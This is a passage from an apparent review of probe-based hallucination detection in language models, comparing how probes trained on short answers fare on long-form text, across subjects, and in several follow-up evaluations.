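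Later sentences also depend on earlier ones. Suppose the Harrow biography has already said that she was born in 1852 and that her bridge opened in 1887. The model may then add that she was 35 at the time. The bridge actually opened in 1894, when she was 42, but 35 follows from the text so far, and ten fresh continuations would probably all give it. The earlier sentence leads the model to repeat one error where its guesses would otherwise have varied. Neither experiment measured how often this happens, and Zhao and colleagues found that earlier mistakes were not the main reason long answers become less accurate.

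There is less evidence on how an entity's position in the answer affects detection. A short answer comes right after the question, while an entity in a long answer may come hundreds of tokens later, with activations unlike any in the training data of a probe built on short answers. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) reports that probes applied before the model answers perform nearly as well as later checks when answers are short and constrained, but fall behind them as tasks get harder and answers longer. Those probes have no access to the answer, so their decline may come from missing information and is weak evidence about a probe that reads each entity as it appears.

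A change of subject can make a probe less accurate even when length stays the same. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, the probe trained on LongFact scored 71.1% on biographies, six points less than one trained on biographies and slightly less than the untrained "True" or "False" prompt. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues likewise found that probes for text based on a source generalised poorly from one task to another. By contrast, Obeso and colleagues' probes did no worse on HealthBench, but LongFact++ has medical topics and the training set held about 25,000 answers. Some of the 0.10 gap between short and long training could therefore reflect the difference between trivia and LongFact's subjects. An experimenter could separate the effects of length and subject by asking a model for the same facts twice, once as short questions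 and once within a paragraph.

Noisier labels probably lower every score on long text, but they don't easily explain why the untrained methods did so much worse than the probes. Both were scored against the same labels, and the adapter probes still reached 0.90. Noise would explain the difference only if much of the probes' lead came from learning the annotating model's mistakes.

### Later tests of the probes

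Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, used the LongFact annotations to compare linear probes with small neural networks. They report an AUROC on LongFact of 0.95 for the networks and 0.90 for the linear probes. These results need checking before anyone relies on them, because the accuracy column repeats the AUROC figures exactly, and perplexity scores 0.30 on TriviaQA, so far below chance that its ranking may have been reversed.

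In Obeso and colleagues' tests on long answers, the annotating model marked where each entity began and ended, but a detector in practical use has to find those boundaries itself. *Features as Rewards* (2026) trains one probe to predict whether a token belongs to the same entity as the token before it, and a second to predict whether the resulting entity is hallucinated.

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports the least favourable result. It tested the probes released by Obeso and colleagues, treating each answer as a single entity. On long-form datasets, these probes did about as well as chance, as did the other probes in the study, even though those from Obeso and colleagues had a larger training set and more detailed labels. Part of the failure may come from judging whole answers instead of individual entities, because if the highest token score decides the verdict, each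 extra name is another chance for a false alarm. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Obeso and colleagues also scored MATH solutions by their highest token score, and their linear probes reached 0.85 and 0.86.
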